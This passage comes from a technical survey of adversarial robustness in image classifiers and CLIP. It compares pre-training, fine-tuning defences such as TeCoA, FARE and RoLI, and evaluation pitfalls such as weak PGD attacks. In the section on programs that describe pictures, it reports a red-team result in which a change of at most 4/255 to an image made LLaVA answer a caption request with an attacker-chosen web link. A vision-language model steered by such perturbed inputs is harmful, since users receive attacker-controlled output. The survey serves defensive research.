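| Cars | 74.5% / 81.3% | 53.6% / 18.6% | 3.5% / 2.5% |
| Food | 74.5% / 78.9% | 28.2% / 22.3% | 2.5% / 0.2% |
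| Alphabet | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 2.9% | 99.7% / 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the gap shrinks from 56 points to 18, so about two thirds of it arose because PGD failed to find adversarial examples for the network trained from scratch.

On Flowers the order reverses, and a further result confirms that PGD was failing there. When the limit was raised from 0.5 to 2.0, PGD still left the network trained from scratch with 39.3% accuracy. Every change within a limit of 0.5 is also within a limit of 2.0, so the network's true accuracy at 2.0 can't be above the 3.5% that AutoAttack left at 0.5. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 35.8% of the test images. Gradient masking is the likely reason, since a network can easily become overconfident on a small training set. Zhang and colleagues overlook this reversal when they write that the fine-tuned networks were less robust by every criterion.

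Pre-training still lowered robustness on the other six datasets, although by less than five points on Pets, Cars and Food. The gap is largest on Alphabet, which the group made by shifting the 26 letters and adding random noise. A network trained from scratch on Alphabet is almost immune to attacks at this limit, while one pre-trained on ImageNet has no robustness. Both classify the letters almost perfectly without an attack.

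Neither way of training gives useful protection on photographs. At a limit of 2.0, only a quarter of the usual one, PGD reduced the pre-trained networks' accuracy to below 1% on all seven datasets, and that of the networks trained from scratch to below 7% on every dataset except Flowers and Alphabet.

### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

Zhang's group attributes the damage to non-robust features, the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. They propose that a network learns these patterns from ImageNet and keeps many of them through fine-tuning. They tested this with universal perturbations, each of which is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any picture to make a network answer with one chosen class. Because the same pattern has to work on many pictures, it can't depend on the details of any one of them, so it gives some idea of what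 the network responds to in general.

For the Alphabet network trained from scratch, the pattern for the letter A contained visible edges of an A. For the fine-tuned network, the pattern looked like noise, but when shown the pattern on its own, the network classified it as an A with 100% confidence. The same pattern already worked very well on versions of the network from the start of fine-tuning, when it had seen few letters, so the network is very unlikely to have learned the weakness from them.

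For the other datasets, they made patterns on the ImageNet network before any fine-tuning. These clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks and hardly affected those trained from scratch. This is good evidence that specific weaknesses survive fine-tuning, and it means that an attacker could make a pattern on a public backbone without access to the classifier that a company built from it. It doesn't show that fine-tuned networks have more weaknesses in total, because a network trained from scratch has its own, which a pattern made on an unrelated network would mostly fail to exploit.

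Results with frozen backbones fit the same account. When the group trained only a new final layer on ImageNet features, accuracy under PGD ranged from 0% to 10.3% and was lower on every dataset than with full fine-tuning. A weak attack can only overstate robustness, so these low figures are more trustworthy than the high ones for training from scratch.

How much a network lost also depended on the pre-training:

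- **Similarity to ImageNet.** The more a dataset differed from ImageNet, the larger the share of its accuracy that the fine-tuned network tended to lose under attack.
- **Size of the backbone.** From ResNet-18 to a Wide ResNet-101 about eleven times as large, average accuracy under PGD rose from 16.7% to 29.6%.
- **Pre-training data.** The group also compared two pre-training sets of 50,000 pictures each. With CIFAR-10 instead of ten animal classes from ImageNet, accuracy under PGD on Pets rose from 17.0% to 26.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.9%.

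All three trends rest on ten-step PGD at the tiny limit. Given what AutoAttack did to the main comparison, they are only provisional.

### CLIP under small attacks

A larger training set did not protect CLIP either. It has about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet, and zero-shot classification needs no fine-tuning that might damage what CLIP has learned. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with AutoAttack at 2/255, using 1,000 pictures from each of 14 datasets. Clean accuracy was 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% on the other 13 datasets. Under attack, the model classified only one of the 14,000 pictures correctly.

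### Two ways to repair it

Training CLIP already takes a lot of compute, and training it adversarially from the beginning would multiply that. Researchers instead fine-tune the pre-trained image encoder briefly on adversarial images, usually made from ImageNet. They then test it zero-shot on other datasets, since one round of fine-tuning can serve many tasks.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first such method, TeCoA. It keeps the text network frozen and uses its class descriptions as the targets. Let $\phi$ be the image network, $\psi$ the text network and $t_k$ the description of class $k$. The logits are the similarities $f_k(z) = \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))$, and training solves

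$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with text vectors in place of a trained final layer. It raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in this loss. It depends only on ImageNet's class descriptions, so the network can lose distinctions that ImageNet doesn't test. It also ignores the length of the image vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. That does no harm in zero-shot classification, but other programs that use CLIP's vectors also depend on their length.

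Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the network to give an attacked picture the same vector that the original CLIP, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, gave the unaltered one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Keeping the vectors close also limits how far any similarity can move, including similarities to descriptions that never appeared in training. For two image vectors $u$ and $v$ and any text vector $t$,

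$$|\cos(u,t) - \cos(v,t)| \le \frac{2\,\|u - v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}$$

For example, if the original vector has length 10 and the attacked one is at distance 1 from it, no similarity can change by more than 0.2. This guarantee is weak because real photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a matching caption, so a change of 0.2 could easily alter the answer. FARE's robustness therefore has to be measured.

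Fine-tuning CLIP with FARE takes little computation compared with CLIP's original training. The original training went through 400 million images 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion passes. FARE goes through ImageNet twice, with ten attack steps and one training step per image each time. That makes about 28 million passes, or 0.2% of the original number.

### What the repairs cost in clean accuracy

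Nguyen's group compared both methods with its own, CARE, which combines them. In this comparison, the fine-tuning and the final AutoAttack both used a limit of 4/255:

| Image network | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
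| CARE | 78.1% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 34.5% |

TeCoA loses no clean accuracy on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, but it loses 18.9 points on the other datasets, compared with 12.0 for FARE. The gap is wider on Cars, whose classes are individual car models that ImageNet's labels don't separate. Clean accuracy there falls from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA but only to 63.8% with FARE. On satellite pictures, it falls from 62.6% to about 20% with either method.

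FARE's small lead under attack on the 13 datasets is less meaningful. One of them, PCAM, contains tissue images in two classes, so guessing gets 50%. FARE scores 50.0% there on unaltered images and 50.2% under attack, so it probably gives nearly every image the same answer. A classifier that does this resists attacks but is useless. Without PCAM, TeCoA averages 30.9% and FARE 31.0%. At this limit, FARE's real advantage is that it loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA while reaching the same robustness on unfamiliar classes.

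Fine-tuning with a smaller perturbation limit reduces the loss of clean accuracy further. At 2/255, FARE loses only 6.1 points on the 13 datasets and has 43.1% accuracy under attacks of the same size. Its accuracy falls to 20.5% when attacks can reach 4/255.

### Newer repairs

Later methods mostly add terms to these two losses. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints from the original CLIP to TeCoA to reduce overfitting. CARE trains two copies of the image network, one with each loss. It penalises the copies for drifting apart on unaltered pictures and uses a running average of their weights as the final network. On ViT-L/14, CARE beats both TeCoA and FARE, as the table shows. On the smaller ViT-B/32, the benefit is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues report robust accuracy on the 13 datasets of 25.6% for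 CARE and 23.5% for FARE, but on ImageNet CARE reaches only 25.4%, against 28.6% for TeCoA.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFT, which uses full captions instead of class names. Its loss has two terms. The first trains the model to rate an attacked picture as more similar to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a margin of 0.2, and the second is FARE's loss. The researchers used COCO for fine-tuning with every method because its pictures have captions. Against attacks of size 4/255, DAFT averaged 23.0% robust accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 21.6% for FARE and 16.5% for TeCoA.

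Fine-tuning data appears to matter more than these differences between losses. On the same 11 datasets, the ImageNet-trained versions from Nguyen's comparison average 31.0% for FARE and 30.6% for TeCoA. Clean accuracy shows the same pattern. The COCO-trained versions average about 4 points lower for FARE and about 14 for TeCoA. COCO has far fewer classes than ImageNet, which would hurt a method that protects only the distinctions between its training classes. The two groups also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

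*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) aims to make the model's confidence more reliable after adversarial fine-tuning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that the text network needs protection too, since TeCoA and FARE change only the image network. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack at test time instead of fine-tuning. Such a defence needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically against it, as the multi-resolution defence did.

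### Programs that describe pictures

CLIP's weakness also affects larger systems that use it. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two open models from 2023 that answer questions about pictures, pass the output of CLIP's frozen image network to a language model. An attacker who controls that output can therefore influence the answer. Schlarmann's group made LLaVA answer a caption request with a web link of their choice by changing the image by at most 4/255.

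Untargeted attacks are just as damaging. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9% under attacks limited to 2/255, and to 0.0% at 4/255. Replacing its image network with the FARE version trained at 4/255 gave 68.3% on unaltered pictures, 40.7% at 2/255 and 30.5% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't have to retrain the language model, because FARE keeps the vectors close to those the language model already works with. TeCoA gave lower accuracy on unaltered pictures (63.2%) but slightly higher accuracy at 4/255 (31.7%).

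A model with higher accuracy on clean images can still lose more accuracy under attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*) ran PGD against a larger LLaVA model and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, particularly under larger changes to the images. The study used only one kind of attack on two systems with different designs, so it is unclear which part of Llama's training or architecture helped.

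### Attacks that do not search

The 36-model study by Zimmerli and colleagues seems to contradict these results. Averaged over all attacks, the share of correct answers that become errors, or attack success rate (ASR), falls as the number of training images $D$ or the number of weights $P$ grows. In percentage points, the two separate fits are

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D, \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} P$$

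The rate is therefore about 3.2 points lower with each tenfold increase in images, and about 13.4 points lower with each tenfold increase in weights. Over the study's range of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first formula predicts an improvement of 13.5 points.

These slopes can't simply be added together, because the larger models usually had more training data. The correlation between the two quantities is 0.59, so each separate fit credits one of them with part of the other's effect. A joint fit gives

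$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} P$$

In this fit, the benefit of ten times as much data falls from 3.16 points to 0.46, while the benefit of model size hardly changes. The 0.46 may understate the benefit of data, because among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets almost always did better. Data quality also matters. SigLIP, a family of caption-trained models similar to CLIP, nearly matched the best DINOv2 model's 10.3%, but it was trained on about 155 times as many images.

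Even the joint fit underpredicts the gap between the best DINOv2 model and the ResNet-50. The DINOv2 model has about 45 times as many weights, and the formula predicts a difference of roughly 22 points, but the actual difference was close to 40. Careful selection of images, the architecture and the training method could all account for the rest, and the study can't separate their effects.

The main reason for the apparent contradiction is what the study counts as an attack. It includes random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from COCO, and the existing ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R sets. Many of these changes are large and obvious. None comes from a gradient-based search for a change that fools the model under test. For a picture $x$ and a set of changes $S$, the two kinds of test measure different things:

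$$\text{no search: } \Pr_{\delta \sim S}\big[\text{error on } x + \delta\big], \qquad \text{search: } \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{error on } x + \delta\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes and each has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model. A change picked at random succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try them all succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. Real changes are not independent, but the example shows how a model can do well in the first test and still almost always fail the second.

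Zimmerli's group describes its tests as black-box, meaning the attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients. That alone does not make an attack weak. AutoAttack's Square Attack also works without this access, but it repeatedly searches for a change to the image that fools the model.

Both kinds of test included OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The joint formula gives an attack success rate of about 26% for a model with its 428 million weights and 400 million training images, but the rate under AutoAttack at 2/255 was practically 100%. The low rates for DINOv2 and SigLIP come only from the first kind of test, and Zimmerli's group leaves gradient-based attacks on them to future work.

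## When does adversarial robustness carry over from pre-training to a new task?

An adversarially pre-trained backbone resists attacks on the classes it was pre-trained on. Adapting it to a new task involves replacing its final layer and often changing its other weights too, so how much robustness remains depends on the starting weights of both the backbone and the new final layer. The backbone's weights determine how far a small change to an image can move the features. The final layer usually starts from random weights, and during full fine-tuning its early errors backpropagate into the backbone and alter features that were already robust.

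### Early results

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2020) found that some of a backbone's robustness could transfer to a new task even without attacks during fine-tuning, depending on how similar the two datasets were. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially pre-trained backbones often reached higher accuracy on clean images in new tasks than standard ones.

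Chen and colleagues showed that adversarial pre-training does not need labels. In their rotation task, for example, an attacker alters the picture to make the network predict the wrong angle. Little of the resulting robustness remained after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) lists accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack as 18% for the rotation task, 6% for a task of filling in missing patches and 3% for a jigsaw task, with clean accuracies of 79% to 87%. Most later work therefore uses adversarial training at both stages, as the 2019 study did.

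### Starting from a standard or a robust backbone

Adversarial fine-tuning might make up for a backbone that was never robust. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* using ViT-B and Swin-B, two transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. They started with two versions of each network, both pre-trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one normally and one adversarially with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They then fine-tuned every network adversarially at 8/255 and tested it with ten steps of PGD at the same limit.

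They compared six ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning and linear probing are the two extremes, and the other four freeze the backbone's main weights but adjust or add a small number of others. The table gives Swin-B's robust accuracy, first with the standard backbone and then with the robust one. Caltech256 contains photographs of everyday objects.

| Method | What it trains besides the final layer | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 |
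|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 51.8% / 59.1% | 34.8% / 49.1% |
| Adapter | Small new modules in every layer | 32.8% / 55.7% | 10.3% / 52.7% |
| LoRA | Small corrections to some attention weights | 47.7% / 56.9% | 0.3% / 50.3% |
| Bias tuning | Only the constants that each layer adds | 35.0% / 56.9% | 1.4% / 52.4% |
| Visual prompt tuning | Ten extra input vectors per layer | 35.1% / 57.4% | 18.4% / 53.1% |
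| Linear probing | Nothing | 1.6% / 37.3% | 0.6% / 54.5% |

The robust backbone is better in every row, and the gap is largest for linear probing. A final layer can only separate the features it receives with flat boundaries. If an attack can move the features of a dog to where those of a cat normally lie, no final layer can tell the two apart, however many attacked images it trains on. With a standard backbone, adversarial linear probing gave less than 5% robust accuracy for both networks and both datasets.

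Full fine-tuning can make the pre-trained features more robust, and with enough target data it can nearly close the gap between standard and robust pre-training. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, ViT-B reached 50.5% robust accuracy after standard pre-training and 51.6% after robust pre-training. On Caltech256, with 14,649 training images, it reached 25.9% and 36.7%. But robust pre-training still gave Swin-B a 7.3-point advantage on CIFAR-10, so the amount of target data is not the only factor.

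Hua and colleagues also tested a ViT-B pre-trained in the style of CLIP on about two billion captioned images. With full fine-tuning, it reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech256, both lower than with standard ImageNet pre-training. They concluded that a smaller robust backbone is a better starting point than a larger non-robust one.

The Caltech256 result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. With four of the six methods, the CLIP network's clean accuracy was below 9%. With LoRA, clean and robust accuracy were both 4.86%, as if the network assigned every image to the same class. The training had failed altogether, which suggests that learning from a small dataset to resist attacks of 8/255 was too abrupt a change for this backbone, and that gentler training might have worked better.

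### When linear probing is enough

On Caltech256, adversarial linear probing, which trains only the final layer and takes the least compute, gave the highest robust accuracy of the six methods. To explain this, Hua's group fine-tuned the same robust backbones without attacks, so any remaining robustness had to come from pre-training. The Swin-B had 47.1% robust accuracy on Caltech256 after ordinary linear probing and 0.2% after ordinary full fine-tuning. Training the final layer adversarially added only 7.4 points to the linear probing result, because most of the robustness had already carried over from pre-training.

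On CIFAR-10, ordinary linear probing kept only 21.9%, and its clean accuracy was about 8 points below that of full fine-tuning. Features learned from ImageNet evidently suited Caltech256's photographs better than CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. The group proposed a way to predict which case applies, by comparing linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT), first without attacks and then with them:

$$\text{acc}^T = \frac{\text{acc}(LP_{std}) - \text{acc}(FT_{std})}{\text{acc}(FT_{std})}, \qquad \text{rob}^T = \frac{\text{rob}(LP_{adv}) - \text{rob}(FT_{adv})}{\text{rob}(FT_{adv})}$$

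For Swin-B on Caltech256, linear probing lowers clean accuracy by 3% and raises robust accuracy by 11% compared with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lowers them by 8% and 37%. Across five datasets, the two differences had a correlation of 0.896. Every linear probe was compared with every fully fine-tuned network on the same dataset, so many of the points share a network, and the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent points would provide. The correlation is still useful in practice, because if ordinary linear probing nearly matches ordinary full fine-tuning, adversarial linear probing is likely to do well too.

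### Robust linear initialisation

Linear probing protects the robust features but cannot adapt them, whereas full fine-tuning adapts them but can also damage them. Hua's group combined the two in a method called robust linear initialisation, or RoLI:

1. Attach a random final layer to an adversarially pre-trained backbone.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the final layer on attacked images from the new task.
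3. Keep this layer as the starting point. If the next stage uses adapters or LoRA, set the added parts to zero, so that at first they change nothing.
4. Train adversarially again, now with full fine-tuning or one of the cheaper methods.
5. Stop at the epoch with the best result on validation images.

The reason for the second step lies in how the backbone learns. If $h$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $k$, the gradient that reaches the features is

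$$\nabla_h L = \sum_k p_k\, w_k - w_y$$

A training step therefore pushes the features towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from those of the others. Random weight vectors are unrelated to the classes, so the backbone has to rearrange its features to fit them. After step 2, the vectors match the backbone's existing features and the classifier starts with fewer errors, so less needs to change. This fits the best learning rates for full fine-tuning of Swin-B, which were 0.0005 with a random layer on all five datasets and 0.0001 or 0.00005 with RoLI.

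Averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44, but the gains varied widely between datasets. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with RoLI's average gain over the four methods in the last column.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, random layer | Best of six methods, random layer | Full fine-tuning with RoLI | Average gain |
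|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 59.1% | 60.9% | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 36.7% | 37.4% | 0.0 |
| Caltech256 | 49.1% | 54.5% | 55.4% | +3.5 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 31.6% | 31.6% | 32.0% | −2.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.8% | 45.5% | 45.6% | +9.4 |

Without Stanford Dogs, the average robust gain is 0.7 points instead of 2.44. That dataset is also an unusually easy case for transfer, since its pictures of 120 dog breeds come from ImageNet. Full fine-tuning after linear probing hardly mattered there, and clean accuracy was 91.55% before and after it. So RoLI's gain of 20.8 points over full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized layer came almost entirely from keeping what linear probing had achieved.

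RoLI followed by full fine-tuning beats the best of the six methods on every dataset, by at most 1.7 points. Its main advantage is that users do not have to know in advance which method suits their data. A version that needs less compute, which trains the initial final layer on unaltered images, also works fairly well. It reached 52.9% on Caltech256, achieving more than half of RoLI's gain over a randomly initialized layer.

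Stronger attacks make linear probing look worse. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, linear probing beat adapters under PGD by 45.5% to 42.2%, but adapters won under AutoAttack by 36.3% to 30.9%. At 4/255, linear probing led again under AutoAttack, by 73.5% to 68.5%. Hua's group suggests that robustness inherited from pre-training works best up to the perturbation limit used in pre-training, which was 4/255. RoLI still improves robustness under AutoAttack, with an average gain of 3.53 points at 4/255 on the three datasets with larger images.

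Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, repeated the Stanford Dogs experiment with Swin-B. At 8/255, RoLI raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning under PGD from 24.5% to 36.6%, but bias tuning without RoLI reached 37.2%. At 4/255, RoLI reached 64.6%, while linear probing alone reached 69.0%. Full fine-tuning with a random final layer is a poor choice on this dataset, but bias tuning and linear probing are simpler alternatives than RoLI.

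### A benchmark that favours standard pre-training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reaches a different conclusion about the backbone. It tests 40 backbones, five of them adversarially pre-trained, with two losses, three fine-tuning schedules and six datasets, for 1,440 configurations. The losses are plain adversarial training and TRADES. The schedules are full fine-tuning for either 50 or 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each.

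All the fine-tuning used $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, but the tests also included changes that the networks had not trained on. The tests used unaltered images, corrupted images, and images attacked by AutoAttack under the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ distances. The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The benchmark sums the accuracies over these five kinds of image and six datasets, so dividing the sum by 30 gives the average accuracy.

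With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best network averaged 66.0%. It was a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, with standard pre-training on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes. The same architecture with CLIP-style pre-training averaged 64.7%. The best adversarially pre-trained network averaged 55.4% and came ninth in the benchmark's main ranking, which scores networks by how many other configurations they beat in each test.

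Adversarial pre-training did better when fine-tuning was limited. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the first four places after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning and the first eight with linear probing. But no network did well in either setting. The best averages were 25.8% and 30.4%, less than half of what the best network reached with 50 epochs.

Even 50 epochs is not much training on datasets this small. With batches of 1,042 images, an epoch is one weight update on Flowers, which has 1,020 training images, and about seven on Cars, the largest dataset. The 5-epoch schedule is therefore only about 5 to 35 updates, which leaves little time to change the features and gives a robust backbone an advantage.

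### Pre-training data and individual backbones

The overall winner had seen a much larger dataset than any of the adversarially pre-trained backbones, all of which used the 1,000-class ImageNet. Five architectures allow a comparison on that dataset alone. The table gives average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, with the better of the two losses in each case:

| Architecture | Standard pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
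|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S (small transformer) | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T (smaller ConvNeXt) | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |

When the pre-training data is the same, adversarial pre-training helps two architectures a great deal, makes little difference to the two ConvNeXts and appears to harm ViT-B. Pre-training on ImageNet-22k raises the standard ConvNeXt-B's average by 11.2 points, so much of the disagreement with Hua's group comes from comparing different pre-training datasets. But this larger dataset doesn't help every model, and it lowers the average by 1.8 points for ConvNeXt-T and 11 points for ViT-B.

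The two studies directly contradict each other only on ViT-B, which Hua's group found benefited from adversarial pre-training. They used different pre-trained weights, and the benchmark's robust ViT-B performed strangely throughout. With linear probing, it averaged 5.8% at best over all the tests, so its clean accuracy averaged at most 29%, even if it failed every attacked and corrupted image. In Hua's experiments, adversarial linear probing on a robust ViT-B gave clean accuracies of 79% and 84%. The benchmark's low figures therefore probably reflect a problem with the tuning or with that set of weights. The benchmark limited its search for good training settings to 140 minutes per configuration, so large networks got fewer attempts.

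The benchmark's conclusion that adversarial pre-training brings limited returns in larger models also depends largely on the same network. From medium-sized to large networks, the ranking score rose by 12% for adversarially pre-trained backbones and by 43% for standard supervised ones. Only two of the large backbones, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, had adversarial pre-training. Between the two ConvNeXts trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, the score rose by 32% with adversarial pre-training and by 13% with standard pre-training. These results therefore do not establish the conclusion, though it may still be right.

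Architecture also explains why the two studies disagree about CLIP. In the benchmark, a ViT-B trained with CLIP averaged 42.8%, hardly better than the 41.7% for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. For ConvNeXt-B, CLIP-style pre-training added 10 points. Hua's group tested CLIP only with a ViT, so its negative result may not apply to convolutional networks.

### Other differences between the studies

The length of training explains why the benchmark's ranking changes between 5 and 50 epochs, but not why its results differ from those of Hua's group. The group's robust backbones kept their advantage after 20 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. That is about a million image passes, compared with at most 350,000 in the benchmark.

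The studies largely agree about frozen backbones, and both find that a standard one is a poor choice for adversarial linear probing. They differ on full fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the benchmark allowed different learning rates for the backbone and the final layer, while Hua's group used one rate for both. With separate rates, a randomly initialized final layer can learn quickly while the backbone changes slowly, which gives some of the protection that RoLI provides.

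A smaller perturbation limit helps both robust and standard backbones. A robust backbone keeps more of its inherited robustness at 4/255, as the Stanford Dogs results show. A standard backbone is also easier to train adversarially at 4/255 than at 8/255, where Hua's CLIP network failed altogether on Caltech256. The benchmark's lower limit may therefore have helped standard backbones more than robust ones. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same pair of backbones at both limits, which neither study did.

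The benchmark may also favour standard pre-training, because two of its five kinds of image involve no attack. Suppose a backbone gains 10 points on both unaltered and corrupted images and loses 5 points under each of the three attacks. Its average rises by 1 point although it has become less robust to attack. This effect could easily explain a gap of a few points between two backbones, but it cannot explain all of the standard backbones' success, since on two datasets the best configurations were above 80% on every kind of image.

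In the benchmark, robust backbones also did better when they were fine-tuned with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. All five had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so switching meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES also did better with most of the large standard backbones, so the gain may come from TRADES rather than from the switch.

### Cheaper adversarial fine-tuning

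Freezing most of the network saves less time than one might expect. Zhao and Bagchi timed 40 epochs on Caltech256 with Swin-B on a single processor:

| | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 2.3 hours | 0.7 hours |
| With seven steps of PGD | 13.5 hours | 12.0 hours |

Each attack step still has to backpropagate through the whole network, even if none of its weights will change, so saving time requires an attack that needs less computation. Replacing the seven PGD steps with a single FGSM step cut the time to about a quarter.

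Training from scratch with FGSM can cause robustness to collapse, but Zhao and Bagchi saw no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255 on any of their five datasets when they started from adversarially pre-trained backbones. On Swin-B, FGSM lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, and it slightly raised clean accuracy. The result held under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs and Flowers, where the average differences were at most 0.5 points. Robustness did collapse with full fine-tuning at 16/255. Linear probing remained stable up to 32/255, probably because a frozen backbone cannot adapt to FGSM's narrow set of changes.

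RoLI saves the most time this way because it trains adversarially twice. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using FGSM in both stages cut training time from 749 minutes to 182 and lowered robust accuracy from 36.6% to 35.3%. The experiments used only adversarially pre-trained backbones, so they don't show that FGSM is safe with a standard backbone.

Another way to save computation is to make a backbone robust once and reuse it for many tasks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines two public backbones, fine-tuned on adversarial images, with a third trained only on unaltered local data. The classifier relies on whichever part is more confident. The third backbone protects clean accuracy and can raise it. With backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy on images of house numbers rose from 66.4% to 94.6%,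 probably because the local backbone had been trained on such images.

The gains in robust accuracy exceed 70 points in some cases, but they were measured against a weaker attacker. Lei and colleagues assume that the attacker has the public backbone but doesn't know the new task or the finished classifier. An attacker with access to the whole system could also try to manipulate the confidence scores it uses to choose which part to trust. The results therefore cannot be compared with those of Hua's group, whose attacks used the gradients of the fine-tuned network.

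### Diffusion models as backbones

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and its training requires neither labels nor attacks. Yagoda and colleagues tested whether it also learns robust features. They first add a chosen amount of noise to the image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

Here $n$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the time step $t$ grows, so later steps add more noise. The noisy image goes through the frozen diffusion network, and a small classifier learns from the features of one of the network's blocks. Noise could help by masking small adversarial changes, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, raising $t$ from 10 to 90 lowered one version's clean accuracy from 88% to 73% but raised its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 2% to 39%. On ImageNet, a linear classifier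 had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

These robust accuracies are not reliable. The paper reports 56% under AutoAttack for one CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 44.4% under adaptive PGD. AutoAttack includes adaptive PGD, so a valid AutoAttack figure cannot be higher. Another classifier had 60.6% under PGD and only 4% under AutoAttack. Random noise is a likely cause, because the classifier may label the same attacked image differently each time. The paper also gives no perturbation limit for these tests. Yagoda and colleagues rank their method below the best adversarially trained networks and recommend it mainly because it needs little computation.

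### Choosing a backbone and a method

In the table, a short budget means a few epochs or a mostly frozen backbone, and a long one means full fine-tuning until validation accuracy stops improving.

| Starting backbone | Budget | Best-supported choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially pre-trained, target images similar to ImageNet's | Short | Adversarial linear probing with FGSM, for attacks no larger than those in pre-training. For larger attacks, adapters or bias tuning. |
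| Adversarially pre-trained, target images unlike ImageNet's | Short | Adapters or brief full fine-tuning, with FGSM at up to 8/255. |
| Adversarially pre-trained | Long | RoLI followed by full adversarial fine-tuning. |
| Standard, any kind | Short | Switch to an adversarially pre-trained backbone. |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B from ImageNet-22k or captioned images | Long | Full adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES, tested only at 4/255. |
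| Standard or CLIP-trained ViT | Long | Full adversarial fine-tuning, not a cheaper method. A robust backbone is probably better, but the two studies disagree about ViT-B. |
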